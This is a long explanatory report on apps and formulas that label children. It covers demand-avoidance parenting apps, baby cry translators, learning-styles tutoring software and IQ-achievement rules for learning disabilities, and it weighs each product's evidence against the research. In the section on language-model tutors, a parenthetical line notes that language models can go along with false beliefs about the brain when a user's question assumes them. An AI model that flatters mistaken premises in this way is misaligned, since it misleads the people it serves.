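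A mistaken label could also hide a medical problem. The PDA Society's guidance lists "my legs don't work" among the excuses children use to avoid demands, and a DAAQ question about avoidance includes saying "I don't feel well". These remarks are sometimes excuses, but sometimes the child does have sore legs or feel ill, and a parent whose app has described such remarks as typical of PDA may be slower to check. Toileting problems are a particular concern, because they can have medical causes and the DAAQ covers children who withhold urine or stool. Carlozzi and colleagues warn against assuming that these problems are features of PDA, but an app could easily leave out the warning.

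Rejecting the label and following the standard advice also carries a risk. If a child really is panicking, sticker charts and penalties may set off the escalation that O'Nions and Happé feared. Practising psychologists in one set of accounts did not consider the construct necessary for their work. They had success with demand-avoidant children by looking for each child's underlying needs and drawing on several approaches.

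### A parenting app without the label

Understood, an American non-profit that supports people with learning and thinking differences, has built an AI tool on a different basis. Understood's *FAQs* describe its Parent Coach as a free trial version that deals only with getting a child to stop using a screen. It is for parents of children aged roughly 5 to 10 with conditions such as ADHD or dyslexia. The parent describes a recent struggle, and in about three minutes the tool offers reassurance, a short explanation and one strategy to try. Parents who create an account can come back later to work out what went wrong.

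The strategies come from behavioural parent training, in which therapists typically teach parents to give clear instructions, praise co-operation and respond consistently when a child refuses. Researchers have tested this method in controlled trials. *Families with neurodevelopmental diagnoses are not 'Hard to Reach'* (Sim, Dalgarno and colleagues, 2025) describes the evidence for it in ADHD as good, but says the best focus and format are still unsettled. *Behavioral parent training for disruptive behaviors in school-age children with autism* reports on a Dutch trial that randomly assigned the parents of 97 autistic children to face-to-face training, a partly online version or a waiting list. The waiting list shows how much children improve without training, a comparison that the Paradigm Shift pilot lacked.

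The evidence for the training does not show that Parent Coach works. A course with a therapist lasts for weeks and gives parents a chance to practise, while Parent Coach offers a three-minute conversation, and Understood cites no trial of the tool. Much of the research also concerns ADHD, so a parent of a child with dyslexia alone has less reason to rely on it. Understood still has an easier task than Learning Yogi, because it starts from a method that works in at least one form and can test the tool by counting arguments about screens, without first establishing that a disputed condition exists.

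Many families could plausibly use either product. Among the children in the DAAQ study, 45% had also been diagnosed with ADHD. A parent of one of these children could ask both apps about the same fight over a tablet. One might suggest a clear instruction followed by praise, and the other might suggest avoiding instructions altogether. No published trial shows which advice that parent should follow.

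## Apps that claim to say why a baby is crying

Unlike the demand avoidance apps, which rely on the parent for a label, a cry translator supplies its own. The parent holds a phone near the baby or leaves a monitor by the cot, and the screen soon shows "hungry" or "sleepy". Several makers test these answers and publish accuracy figures, but the figures mean little unless somebody knew why the babies in the test were crying.

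### What the products promise

Philips sells a monitor that takes up to a minute to sort a cry into one of five types. According to Philips' *How does the Cry Translation feature work*, the software comes from the company Zoundream and draws on "more than 100,000 hours" of recorded crying. Zoundream also supplies CryAssist, a similar feature in a Maxi-Cosi monitor. Maxi-Cosi tells parents in its advertising that "now you'll know what they're saying".

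Phone apps offer much the same thing for less money. According to its App Store listing, BabyReco's *Cry Analyzer · Baby Translator* costs $29.99 a year and picks the most likely of five needs within five seconds. *Cry Translator*, also on the App Store, costs $4.99. MediaPost's *Waaa! Can We Now Understand What Baby Is Saying?* describes Baby Cry Insights, an app from the start-up Ubenwa Health.

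| Product | Reasons it can give |
|---|---|
| Philips Avent monitor | sleepy, hungry, uncomfortable, needs a burp, irritated |
| Maxi-Cosi See Pro monitor | sleepy, hungry, fussy, gassy, agitated |
| BabyReco's Baby Translator | hunger, sleepiness, burping, belly pain, discomfort |
| Cry Translator | hungry, tired, upset, stressed, bored |
| Baby Cry Insights | hungry, uncomfortable, in pain |

All five lists include hunger, but only one includes boredom. Philips and Maxi-Cosi offer different lists even though they use the same supplier. These differences suggest that the companies aren't all working from one agreed finding, though they don't prove that cries have no types.

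The advertised accuracy is high. swiss.tech's *Decoding baby cries with the help of AI*, a promotional article, gives 92% for Zoundream's technology. A retail listing, CatalogAPI's *See Pro 360-Degree Baby Monitor w/ CryAssist & Parent Unit*, gives 89% for babies under six months. FIRSTASCENT advertises "over 80%" for its Japanese app, *Cry Analyzer*. But Philips (2025) states in a leaflet that its monitor is not a medical device, and BabyReco states the same about its app, which it lists in the App Store's Medical category.

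Some users have noticed that the answers change during a single bout of crying. A reviewer on the App Store's *Cry Analyzer* page tried the app three times and got the top answers "66% Angry", "70% Hungry" and "70% Sleepy". This is a single anecdote, but Philips has planned for the same problem. Its monitor stops translating for a few minutes after each result, which hides any inconsistency without making the answers more reliable. According to Philips' *Cry Translation result seems inaccurate* (2026), the pause is partly meant to avoid confusing parents with "different translations in a very short period of time".

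### Where the categories come from

The idea that each cause has its own cry predates the apps. Researchers in the 1960s described separate cries for birth, pain, hunger and pleasure, and early studies suggested that mothers and trained nurses could tell them apart by ear. Some developers still start from such expertise. Lichuan Liu, an engineer at Northern Illinois University, told Smithsonian magazine (*A Translator for Baby Cries?*) that her team built its cry translator after nurses and paediatricians said the sound of a cry gave them clues.

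The best-known popular theory of what babies' cries mean is Dunstan Baby Language. Priscilla Dunstan, an Australian former mezzo-soprano, proposed that babies everywhere make five sounds before they start crying in earnest. "Neh" supposedly means hunger, "owh" sleepiness and "heh" discomfort. The theory spread through television and a commercial set of recordings, which engineers later used to train classifiers. One team could extract only 83 usable cries from the recordings, about 400 seconds of sound. Its software sorted them almost perfectly, but a model can memorise its training data when there are so few examples.

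Another common source is Donate a Cry, a public campaign begun around 2015 in which people recorded their babies and chose a reason for the crying. The resulting dataset has 457 recordings, in categories that include hunger, tiredness, discomfort, burping and pain. BabyReco's five needs are similar, but BabyReco doesn't name its training data and describes the cries in it as "tagged by experts".

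An expert who labels a cry from a recording alone has to guess its cause. Parents' guesses can draw on when the baby last ate, but their labels then partly reflect that timing, which the software isn't given.

### How a cry classifier works

The software finds the crying in a recording, cuts it into pieces and turns each piece into numbers. One method measures chosen features, such as pitch, duration and roughness (the harsh quality caused by irregular vibration of the vocal folds). Another makes a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time, and passes it to a neural network designed for images.

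The model trains on thousands of these pieces, each labelled. It then scores a new cry in each category, and the app displays the highest score. As with the score for compulsive rigidity, 70% for "hungry" means at best that people labelled about 70% of similar-sounding cries "hungry".

Zoundream's 92% depends heavily on how the cries were labelled. The figure comes from *Multi-modal analysis of infant cry types characterization* (Laguna, Pusil and colleagues, 2023), a study of 38 newborns at a Barcelona hospital. Four of its ten authors worked for Zoundream. The researchers recorded 156 episodes of crying and sorted them into five types by both circumstances and sound. They defined a "hungry" cry, for instance, as one that comes before a feed and is short, rhythmic and within a certain pitch range. They left out any cry the experts disagreed on.

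The software scored 92% at recovering categories that the researchers had defined partly by sound, with the hard cases removed. A parent using the app at home would still encounter those cases. The swiss.tech article also reports that the researchers found hunger cries to be rhythmic and short, but that was part of how they had defined hunger cries.

Laguna and colleagues also found differences between the types in brain activity and blood oxygen, which were not part of the definitions. These are more interesting, but a baby about to feed may well differ physically from one that has just fed, and that wouldn't show that the difference can be heard.

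### A test with 24 babies

Lockhart-Bouron, Anikin and colleagues (2023) ran the most careful test of the basic idea in *Infant cries convey both stable and dynamic information about age and identity*. They recorded 24 healthy babies at home around Saint-Étienne, France, for 48 hours at a time, at up to four ages between 15 days and three and a half months, collecting about 3,600 hours of sound.

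For every bout of crying, parents wrote down what they thought the cause was, what they tried and what worked. The researchers labelled each cry by what worked, so if feeding stopped it, they recorded hunger even if the parent had suspected a dirty nappy. The parent's guess matched the successful action 75% of the time. After discarding noisy recordings and rare or unknown causes, the researchers had 39,201 short cries, each labelled as hunger, discomfort or isolation (wanting contact or attention).

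The team then trained a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, on ten acoustic features. They tested it on cries from different recording sessions, so that it couldn't succeed by recognising a television in the background. It was right 36% of the time, or 35% when the team used the parents' guesses as labels, compared with 33.3% for random guessing among the three causes.

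Each baby may signal the reason for its crying in its own way, which a general model would miss, so the researchers trained models on one baby's cries and tested them on cries from other recording sessions with the same baby. Average accuracy was 38%, but results varied so much that the researchers could not distinguish this from chance.

People did no better at identifying why a baby was crying. In one experiment, 146 adults rated a baby's cries to get used to them, then tried to identify the causes of new ones, and 34.8% of their answers were right. In a second, 102 adults practised on 69 cries, learning the recorded cause after each guess, and scored 35.4%. Parents were no more accurate than non-parents. The British Psychological Society concludes that parents who know why their own baby is crying can probably tell from the situation, such as the time since the last feed.

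The cries did contain other information. From a single cry, the software identified the right baby among 24 about 28% of the time, compared with about 4% by chance. It identified the baby's age group, out of four, about 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Lockhart-Bouron and colleagues think that a cry signals who the baby is and how distressed it is, but that the adult has to work out why the baby is crying.

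The labels may be wrong, because the action that stops a cry doesn't prove what caused it. Feeding, for example, can comfort a lonely baby. Wrong labels could hide a real pattern, but if the labels were right even two-thirds of the time, software that detected the true cause would agree with them about two-thirds of the time, far more than 36%. Any company whose training labels come from parents has the same problem.

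A better objection is that the cries lasted less than a second on average. Parents hear whole bouts of crying, and the pauses or rhythm might matter. *Speech transformer models for extracting information from baby cries* (Bonafos, Rouch and colleagues, 2025), from the same laboratory, partly addressed this. It tested five large audio models, most of them trained on speech, on longer recordings from the same project, averaging 51 seconds. The models identified the cause 41% to 46% of the time, and two of the five did better than chance by the paper's criterion.

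This is the strongest evidence against the 2023 result, but the best model is still wrong more than half the time. Bonafos and colleagues themselves "remain unconvinced" that it detects causes. Babies might, for example, be slightly more distressed on average when hungry than when lonely, and a model that measured only distress would then do better than chance.

The same models scored 84% to 86% on Donate a Cry, but Bonafos and colleagues call that result unreliable because nobody knows which recordings come from the same baby. If one baby appears ten times, mostly labelled "hungry", a model can learn to recognise the baby and predict "hungry". The French recordings show that babies can be identified by their cries, so this is a real risk. Donate a Cry also has far more examples of some causes than others, so a model can score well by favouring the most common answer.

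Research on toddlers has had similar results. Israeli and German researchers studied the sounds toddlers made when they were distressed, calling a parent or asking for food. Xinhua's *AI can recognize animal sound patterns but may miss their meaning* (2026) reports that two advanced AI systems grouped the sounds better than traditional analysis did, but sometimes grouped sounds with different meanings together or separated sounds with the same meaning.

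The categories now also appear in tests of general-purpose AI. *ChildVox* (2026), a benchmark for audio models, includes a task in which the model must name "the most likely cause of the cry" as hunger, loneliness or discomfort. Its definitions closely follow the French study's. If the labels are the same too, a model with a perfect score would have predicted which action calmed each baby.

### Pain is easier to detect

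Pain is more likely than other causes to have a distinct sound, for a physical reason. *Pain cues override identity cues in baby cries* reports that the vocal folds vibrate less steadily in pain cries than in cries of discomfort, which partly masks which baby is crying. Researchers can also label pain cries without relying on anyone's opinion, by recording babies during vaccinations. Bonafos and colleagues' models distinguished vaccination cries from bath-time cries with 68% to 80% accuracy in one set of 25 babies, but failed on another set with only two cries per baby.

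ChatterBaby is a free app from researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles. Parga, Lewin and colleagues trained it on 691 cries (*Defining and distinguishing infant behavioral states using acoustic cry analysis*, 2019). Of these, 353 came from vaccinations and ear-piercings. The caretaker and two of the researchers labeled the other 338 "hungry" or "fussy", and the researchers dropped any cry on which the three disagreed.

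The software identified 91% of the pain cries and correctly labeled 68% of the others as not pain. Its accuracy across all three categories was 71.5%, but most of the correct labels were for pain cries. The published figures imply that it correctly labeled only about half of the hungry and fussy cries.

Pain cries made up 51% of those recordings, but they are much rarer at home. In the French study, parents attributed only about 0.2% of cries to pain. If the true figure were five times higher, 10 cries in 1,000 would be from pain. An app with ChatterBaby's sensitivity and specificity would flag 9 of them along with about 317 other cries, so fewer than 3% of its pain alerts would be right. Ubenwa reported that 45% of the cries in two months of testing "indicated pain". That figure is very unlikely to be accurate, even if parents open an app mainly when they are worried.

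It is also unclear whether the software detects pain or just intense crying. When Parga and colleagues ran it on babies whose parents reported colic (long, unexplained crying), it gave an average pain probability of 73%, compared with 67% for the needle cries. The researchers suggest that colic may be painful and that doctors might consider pain relief. But the colic cries were also more intense than the needle cries, so software that detected only intensity would produce the same result. This makes the result weak grounds for giving a baby medicine.

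### Why the app can seem right at home

The app will still seem to work for many parents, because feeding often soothes a baby who isn't hungry. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a baby cries 100 times, 30 times from hunger and 70 times from tiredness, loneliness or discomfort. Feeding stops the crying all 30 times the baby is hungry. It also stops it 49 of the other 70 times, because sucking and being held are soothing.

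Now suppose that the app ignores the sound and displays "hungry" every time. The parent feeds the baby, and the crying stops on 79 occasions out of 100. The app appears to be 79% accurate, but it was right only 30% of the time. A parent could check an app for this problem by sometimes offering a feed when it displays "sleepy" and seeing whether that works just as often, but few people would experiment like that in the middle of the night.

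Parents' feedback can then train the software to repeat the mistake. According to Babylist, users of the Maxi-Cosi monitor can report whether its guidance helped, and Zoundream uses the reports to improve its algorithm. In the invented example, parents would confirm the wrong cause after 49 of the 79 successful feeds. Retraining a model on those reports would make it label cries "hungry" more often, and parents would keep confirming that label.

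One parent writes in MadeForMums' *This small baby monitor detail helped us survive sleep regressions* that CryAssist made mistakes at first but became more accurate with feedback. The software may have improved, but the baby was also getting older and the parent was getting to know the baby. A company could distinguish between these explanations by comparing its software with a program that has no microphone and uses only the times the baby last ate and slept.

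## Teaching software that adapts to "learning styles"

Many pupils report that they like diagrams, or that they would rather hear an explanation than read one. Some teaching software asks about these preferences in a questionnaire, or infers them from a pupil's clicks, and uses them to decide how to present a lesson. The theory behind this is very popular. *Providing Instruction Based on Students’ Learning Style Preferences Does Not Improve Learning* (Rogowsky, Calhoun and Tallal, 2020) cites a survey in which 93% of teachers from the UK and 96% from the Netherlands agreed that people learn better when they receive information in their preferred style.

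### Preferences and the matching claim

Researchers accept that people have preferences about how they study. *Learning Styles*, an influential review by Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues (2008), notes that people readily state such preferences and answer fairly consistently from one day to the next. The disputed claim, which researchers call the matching or meshing hypothesis, is that pupils learn more when the teaching matches their preference. Having a preference doesn't show this, since a pupil can enjoy videos and still learn more from practice questions.

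Reviewers had counted 71 schemes for sorting learners by 2004. Two of them are especially common in software, according to Nawarathne, Haddela and Kodagoda (2026), in *Integrating Generative Artificial Intelligence with Learning Style Models*, a review of 41 studies. VARK sorts people into visual, auditory, read/write and kinesthetic learners, the last of whom supposedly learn best by doing and handling things. The Felder-Silverman model, which Richard Felder and Linda Silverman devised in 1988 for engineering students, has four dimensions:

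- sensing (facts and procedures) or intuitive (theories and meanings)
- visual (pictures and diagrams) or verbal (written and spoken explanations)
- active (trying things out) or reflective (thinking things through)
- sequential (small steps) or global (large leaps)

The Index of Learning Styles, a free 44-question form, has 11 two-choice questions for each of its four dimensions. A student who chooses the visual answer six times counts as visual, and one who chooses it five times counts as verbal. Felder and Spurlin (2005), in *Applications, Reliability and Validity of the Index of Learning Styles*, call both preferences mild and expect such students to move easily between the two categories. In one group of engineering students, 58% had only a mild preference on the active-reflective dimension. Software that puts every student in a category could give two students different lessons because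 they answered one question differently.

Different ways of identifying a pupil's learning style don't always agree. In a Greek study that the British Psychological Society describes, nearly 200 pupils chose their preferred style, and their choices did not match their teachers' judgments. Rogowsky and colleagues describe another study, in which 394 secondary students took two learning styles questionnaires with similar-sounding categories. The results did not correlate, which is a failure of convergent validity. Neither questionnaire was VARK or the Index of Learning Styles, so the failure doesn't necessarily apply to those two, but it is a reason to check whether they have the same problem.

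### The crossover test

Pashler and colleagues set out the kind of experiment that could support the matching claim. Researchers first sort learners by style. They then randomly assign the learners in each group to different teaching methods and give everyone the same test at the end. To support the claim, the results must show a crossover interaction, meaning that the best method for one group is not the best method for the other. Here are two invented sets of average test scores, one of which passes:

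| Experiment | Learners | Taught with diagrams | Taught with narration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Visual | 80 | 65 |
| Passes | Auditory | 60 | 70 |
| Fails | Visual | 80 | 60 |
| Fails | Auditory | 70 | 65 |

In the experiment that passes, visual learners do best with diagrams and auditory learners do best with narration. If the groups are the same size, matching lessons to styles gives an average score of 75, compared with 70 if everyone gets diagrams and 67.5 if everyone gets narration. Finding out each pupil's style would therefore be worthwhile.

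In the experiment that fails, both groups do better with diagrams. Matched pupils still average 72.5 and unmatched pupils 65, so a company could truthfully advertise that matching adds 7.5 points. But giving everyone diagrams would raise the average to 75 without the need for a styles test.

An experiment can meet this standard even if one group outscores the other with every teaching method, as long as each group has a different best method. Pashler and colleagues also accept that sorting pupils might sometimes be worthwhile without a full crossover, for instance if a method helped one group and made no difference to the other. They found no such result in research on learning styles.

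### What the experiments found

In a literature of several thousand articles, Pashler and colleagues found only one study that arguably passed. Its researchers sorted gifted teenagers on a summer psychology course by whether their strength was analytical, creative or practical. Students whose teaching matched their strength did better on two of three kinds of assessment. However, the comparison covered only 112 of the 324 students, and the researchers had removed outliers without saying why. The teaching was also very different from the learning-styles programmes that companies were selling.

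In the study most relevant to software, Massa and Mayer (2006) gave people a computer lesson on electronics with help screens that offered either extra text or extra diagrams. People's stated preferences predicted which kind of help they chose. But learners whose help screens matched their preferences did no better, and this held across nearly 20 measures for sorting visual from verbal learners. Pashler and colleagues concluded that no adequate evidence supported using learning-styles assessments in general teaching, and added that many versions of the idea had "simply not been tested at all".

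Rogowsky and colleagues ran the experiment that Pashler's team had called for, first with adults in 2015 and then with fifth graders in rural Pennsylvania. Each child read one set of passages and listened to another, answered written questions on both, and later took a commercial learning-styles questionnaire. Both groups scored slightly higher when listening, and the visual learners beat the auditory learners at both tasks. If the matching claim were right, visual learners should have done better at reading and auditory learners at listening. An auditory learner's report from the questionnaire would still include advice to tell the teacher that they need to hear difficult material before reading it.

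Only 34 of the 107 children with usable scores had a clear preference, and 12 of those were auditory learners, so this comparison could have missed a modest crossover. In a second analysis, which used all 107, the correlation between the strength of a child's visual preference and how relatively well they did at reading was 0.05, close to zero. A defender of VARK could still object that reading is a separate style from visual learning, and that this experiment had no pictures.

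### A positive average and few crossovers

*Is it really a neuromyth?* (Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger, 2024), a meta-analysis of 21 studies with 1,712 participants, provides the best evidence for matching instruction to learning styles. Learners whose instruction matched their style scored on average 0.31 standard deviations higher than those whose instruction did not. That would move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd, a useful gain if it is real. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.05 to 0.57, and only five of the studies met the researchers' quality standards.

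As the invented scores showed, matching can have a positive average effect even when one method is better for everyone. This happened in one of the 21 studies, Ge (2021), which randomly assigned 140 college students to web-based grammar modules with either narration or on-screen text. Text worked better for both visual and auditory learners, so matching helped the visual learners by 1.20 standard deviations and harmed the auditory learners by 0.74. The average of those two figures is positive, but the sensible conclusion is to give everyone text.

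Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger therefore also counted crossovers, cases in which at least two style groups did better with matched instruction. They found crossovers in 11 of 42 learning measures, or 26%. This was a lenient standard because it included differences of any size, and one of the 11 consists of gains of 0.11 and 0.08. If matching did nothing and the two teaching methods were equally good, each group would do better with matched instruction about half the time by chance, and both would do better about a quarter of the time.

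Some of the crossovers were much larger. In a study of feedback in a flight simulator, matching appeared to help visual learners by 0.61 standard deviations and auditory learners by 1.56. But that study had only 18 trainee pilots, and Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger found no feature that the successful studies shared, so a developer would have no way to predict which lessons would benefit.

Learners' expectations could explain part of the gain. In most of the studies, learners apparently answered questions about their style shortly before the lesson. In one earlier experiment, researchers gave students false results from a learning styles test. The students learned more from materials that matched the false result, but not from materials that matched their real one. So an app that told pupils they were visual learners and then gave them diagrams might raise their scores even if it had chosen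 the label at random.

Skill could also explain any benefit from matching. Clinton-Lisell suggests in KSTP's *Here's what happens when teachers tailor their lessons* that someone who prefers reading has probably practised it more and become better at it. The benefit would then have little to do with a distinct "style", and a reading test might be better than a styles questionnaire at predicting who gains from matching.

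Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger concluded that the benefits of matching were too small and too infrequent to justify widespread use. They point out that letting students hear the words that go with a picture, instead of reading them, has an effect of about 0.70 and requires only one version of the lesson. *The Modality-Specific Learning Style Hypothesis*, a short review from 2018, found no overall improvement from matching. Education Research Report's *Learning Styles, Preferences, or Strategies?* (2025) reproduces the abstract of a review of 17 meta-analyses, which found an effect of only 0.04. That review also found an average correlation of 0.24 in studies that did not test matching, but argued that those studies often confused learning styles with learning strategies, such as how a student revises.

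### What defenders say

Defenders can fairly cite the 0.31 against the claim that there is no evidence for matching, but the best-known defence doesn't depend on matching. In *Are Learning Styles Invalid?*, Felder (2010) replies to Pashler and colleagues that critics have attacked the wrong target. He argues that a teacher should balance different kinds of teaching, so that every student sometimes works in a preferred way and sometimes practises in another. An engineer needs both careful attention to facts and skill with theory, and teaching only to a preference would leave one undeveloped. On this account, a teacher doesn't need to know which student has which style.

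Felder also thinks that students tend to learn more when teaching matches their style. He cites engineering courses in which "intuitive" students did better at theory and "sensing" students did better at practical work. These results show that the questionnaire predicts some differences in performance. But nobody randomly assigned the students to different ways of teaching the same material, so the differences could reflect either a learning style or an aptitude for one kind of work.

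Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, argues that the research shows only that matching teaching to learning styles doesn't improve results, not that the styles don't exist. He is right that these are different claims. The psychologist Daniel Willingham, in *Ask the Cognitive Scientist*, accepts that people who call themselves visual learners will think in pictures when they can, but says that this doesn't help them think. A preference can be real without being useful to a teacher, and it can't justify software sold on the promise that pupils will learn more, because that promise depends on matching improving results.

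Felder also objected to matching because a teacher with a mixed class can't teach everyone in their preferred way at once. Software removes this obstacle because it can give each pupil a different lesson. His other objection, that pupils need practice in the ways of working they like least, still applies.

### How software infers a style

The simplest systems give students a questionnaire and store the result. Others infer a student's style from behaviour, such as how long they spend on videos, how often they open worked examples and whether they post in the forum. These systems either group students with similar habits or train a classifier to predict a questionnaire category from those habits. The classifier is judged against the questionnaire, so 90% accuracy would mean that it usually predicts the category the questionnaire would give, which doesn't show that students learn more from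 the lessons that follow.

Behaviour may also be a poor guide to questionnaire answers. Scientific American's *The Problem with "Learning Styles"* describes a study in which students took the VARK questionnaire and learned their result, yet nearly 70% of them did not study in the corresponding way. Most of those classed as visual learners, for example, did not rely heavily on diagrams. A program that inferred these students' learning styles from how they studied would often contradict their questionnaire results.

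Baihaqi and Hidayah (2026), in *Beyond Local Power*, try to avoid questionnaires by using electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. They present the method as objective and report 70% accuracy at telling visual from verbal learners on the Felder-Silverman model. But training labels for that model usually come from a questionnaire, the Index of Learning Styles. If theirs did, the 70% measures how well brain activity predicts a student's answers to 11 questions, which take a few minutes to answer and are free.

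A score of 70% may also be no better than labelling every student visual. In the engineering groups that Felder and Spurlin list, between 69% and 91% of students were visual learners. A 70% score would mean more in a sample with equal numbers of visual and verbal learners.

Some researchers have dropped the established categories and look for patterns in the data instead. *Study-Strategy Clusters from EdNet Logs Track Engagement, Not Mastery* (2026) grouped online learners by habits such as watching videos, revising and returning to a question after a mistake. It reports that the groups tracked later engagement but not later mastery. Comparing groups on these outcomes is a better test than checking whether they agree with a questionnaire.

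### Tutors built on language models

Before language models, a company that wanted to teach four kinds of learner had to write four versions of a lesson. Now a developer can add "this student is a visual learner" to a prompt and have the model produce a suitable version on demand. In one 2024 project, GPT-4 adapted science texts to middle-school pupils' Felder-Silverman preferences. Another study tried to determine students' styles with ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. (Language models can also go along with false beliefs about the brain when a user's question assumes them.)

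Nawarathne and colleagues describe what a tutor might generate for each VARK style: flowcharts and concept maps for visual learners, narrated explanations for auditory learners, summaries and notes for read/write learners, and simulations and interactive step-by-step guides for kinesthetic learners. In a text-based tutor, the kinesthetic materials could easily mean more reading.

The table of these pairings lists a benefit for each one and cites four studies as evidence. The review describes one as a literature review, another as a study of programming students' confidence and frustration, and the other two as explorations of how generative AI could accommodate VARK preferences or transform education. It describes none of the four as an experiment on whether matching improves test scores. It also lists no experiment in which a language-model tutor taught some students in their own style and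 others in a different one.

The review acknowledges the criticism of learning styles and warns against treating them as fixed traits. At one point it recommends offering the same content in several formats and letting students choose. This is sensible, and Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger also favour teaching everyone through more than one medium. But tutoring software that offers everyone a diagram, a recording and a text doesn't need to identify each student's learning style.

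A tutor could also learn preferences without using the traditional labels. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) tests one such method on simulated students whose instructions specify how they like explanations to begin, such as with a precise definition, a worked example or an analogy. This test can check whether a tutor learns what a student likes, but not whether the student learns more, since the simulated students' preferences are just lines in a prompt.

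### Trials against an unmatched control

Some researchers have compared matched software with an unmatched version, and the results are not very encouraging for developers. Besides Massa and Mayer's electronics lesson and Ge's grammar modules, Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger include a 2020 study in which 75 university students learned to use an electronic pen from web-based instructions. Matching had an effect of 0.26 for read/write learners and −0.08 for auditory learners, so on-screen text was, if anything, slightly better for both groups.

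To test whether matching lessons to learning styles helps, a trial has to compare students given a matched version with students given a version designed for a different style. *The Learning Styles Neuromyth Is Still Thriving in Medical Education* describes a trial in which researchers adapted a learning resource to several styles but compared it only with the original, which was all text. Students with a matched version did significantly better, though the effect was only 0.06 standard deviations. Even that small gain isn't evidence for matching, because the new versions might have helped any student who used them. A software company could easily run the necessary experiment, since it already has all the versions and can assign them at random.

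### How a style label changes expectations

A label that doesn't improve teaching can still affect what people expect of a child. Sun, Norton and Nancekivell (2023), in *Beware the myth*, tested this in three experiments with American participants. In the first, 94 parents and 73 children aged 6 to 12 heard about one student who "learns best" by using their eyes and another who learns best by using their hands, then rated how smart each was on a scale from 1 to 4. Children gave the visual learner 2.88 on average and the hands-on learner 2.26, and parents gave them 3.02 and 2.55. Parents also thought the hands-on learner was sportier, while children saw no clear difference.

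The second experiment made parents and teachers choose which student was smarter, and they tended to pick the visual learner. In the third, 100 parents and 100 teachers guessed the grades of two fifth graders on a 10-point scale, where 6 stood for a B and 7 for a B+:

| Subject | Visual learner | Hands-on learner |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 7.36 | 5.82 |
| Language arts | 7.15 | 5.67 |
| Social studies | 6.96 | 5.55 |
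| Science | 7.62 | 7.80 |
| Art | 8.61 | 9.09 |
| Music | 6.69 | 8.25 |
| Gym | 7.07 | 9.01 |

One possible explanation is that people hear "hands-on" as a polite way of saying "less able". Sun and colleagues think this is unlikely, because participants expected the hands-on learner to do just as well in science. Participants probably weren't thinking of real visual ability either, since they expected the hands-on learner to be better at art.

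These experiments probably exaggerate the effect in a real classroom. The participants knew nothing about the students except how they supposedly learned, whereas a teacher who has marked a child's maths homework for months knows much more. The questions also pushed people to compare the two. The experiments measured expectations, so they don't show that any child got lower grades because of a label.

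Software could put such labels in front of people who don't yet know the child, such as a new teacher. Nawarathne and colleagues suggest that teachers could use dashboards to see mismatches between students' preferences and their performance, and to get recommendations for grouping students by style. The Education Endowment Foundation, a British charity, advises schools against labelling pupils, especially in primary school, in its guide *Learning styles*, last reviewed in October 2025. The guide warns that a label may weaken pupils' belief that they can succeed through effort and give them an excuse for failure. It gives no estimate of how much learning-styles teaching helps, because the foundation found no studies that met its criteria.

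## Formulas and screening software for learning disabilities and dyslexia

A label of specific learning disability can decide whether an American child gets special education. The term covers low achievement in reading, writing or maths that has no other explanation, such as deafness, an intellectual disability or poor teaching. Dyslexia, a difficulty with reading words and spelling, is the best-known kind. US schools began using a formula to identify these disabilities in the 1970s, long before anyone sold AI for the purpose, so researchers have had decades to study what happens when a formula defines a disputed category.

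### The gap between IQ and reading

The federal definition of learning disabilities dates from the late 1960s and refers to a "disorder in one or more of the basic psychological processes" involved in language. *A Misuse of IQ Scores* (Beaujean, Benson and colleagues, 2018) points out that this wording made identification very subjective. In 1977, federal regulations added a measurable criterion, a "severe discrepancy between achievement and intellectual ability" in at least one of seven areas, such as reading comprehension. Each state decided what counted as severe, and most compared a child's IQ with a score on an achievement test.

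Comparing IQ and reading scores seemed reasonable at the time because an IQ score supposedly showed how much a child could learn, and a reading score showed how much the child had learned. If the reading score was far below the IQ score, the poor reading was unexpected and needed an explanation. According to RTI Action Network's *Identifying Learning Disabilities in the Context of Response to Intervention*, early work by Rutter and Yule (1975) suggested that children with this gap were a distinct group. But the poor readers without a gap in that study included children with intellectual disabilities and brain injuries, whom later studies generally left out.

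Karla Stuebing and colleagues tested the rule in a 2002 meta-analysis that compared poor readers with and without a gap. If the gap marks a distinct condition, the two groups should differ in more than the scores used to sort them. Fletcher, Francis and colleagues (2005) report in *Evidence-Based Assessment of Learning Disabilities in Children and Adolescents* that this analysis of 46 major studies and a second, independent one found at most small differences in achievement and cognitive skills. Using a verbal or non-verbal IQ score instead of a full one made no real difference to the results. Other studies found that the two groups had similar long-term prospects and responded similarly to teaching.

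The gap therefore had little clinical utility as well as little validity. Under a rule that required a 15-point gap, for example, a child with an IQ of 100 and a reading score of 80 qualified for help. A classmate with an IQ of 90 and the same reading score did not, although nobody had shown that the two needed different teaching.

Congress stopped requiring a gap between a child's IQ and achievement in 2004, when it amended the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act, but schools could still use one. The regulations that followed also allow response to intervention and "other alternative research-based procedures". In response to intervention, a school gives children well-tested teaching, measures their progress with short, repeated tests, and looks for those who still don't improve. Whichever method a school uses, it must now consider evidence that the child has had appropriate teaching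 in reading or maths.

### How measurement error decides who qualifies

Measurement error was a second problem with the gap rule, and would have remained one even if the gap had marked a real condition. Every test score contains some error, because a child may be tired that day or guess a few answers correctly. Suppose a state sets its cut-off at 15 points, and both tests have a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.90, meaning that 10% of the variation in scores is error. Each test has a variance of 15² = 225 and an error variance of 22.5. If the errors are independent, subtracting one score from the other adds the two error variances, giving 45. The error in the gap therefore has a standard deviation of √45, or about 6.7 points, compared with 4.7 for either test alone.

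A child whose true gap is 15 points will qualify half the time. A child whose true gap is 20 points will qualify about 77% of the time, and will fail to qualify only when error shrinks the gap by more than 5 points.

| True gap | Chance of qualifying | Chance that two rounds of testing disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7% | 13% |
| 10 | 23% | 35% |
| 15 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 77% | 35% |
| 25 | 93% | 13% |

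Averaging four rounds of testing would halve the error, and the child with a true gap of 20 would then qualify about 93% of the time. Fletcher and colleagues mention a 1980 proposal to do this but estimate it would take 10 to 12 hours per child.

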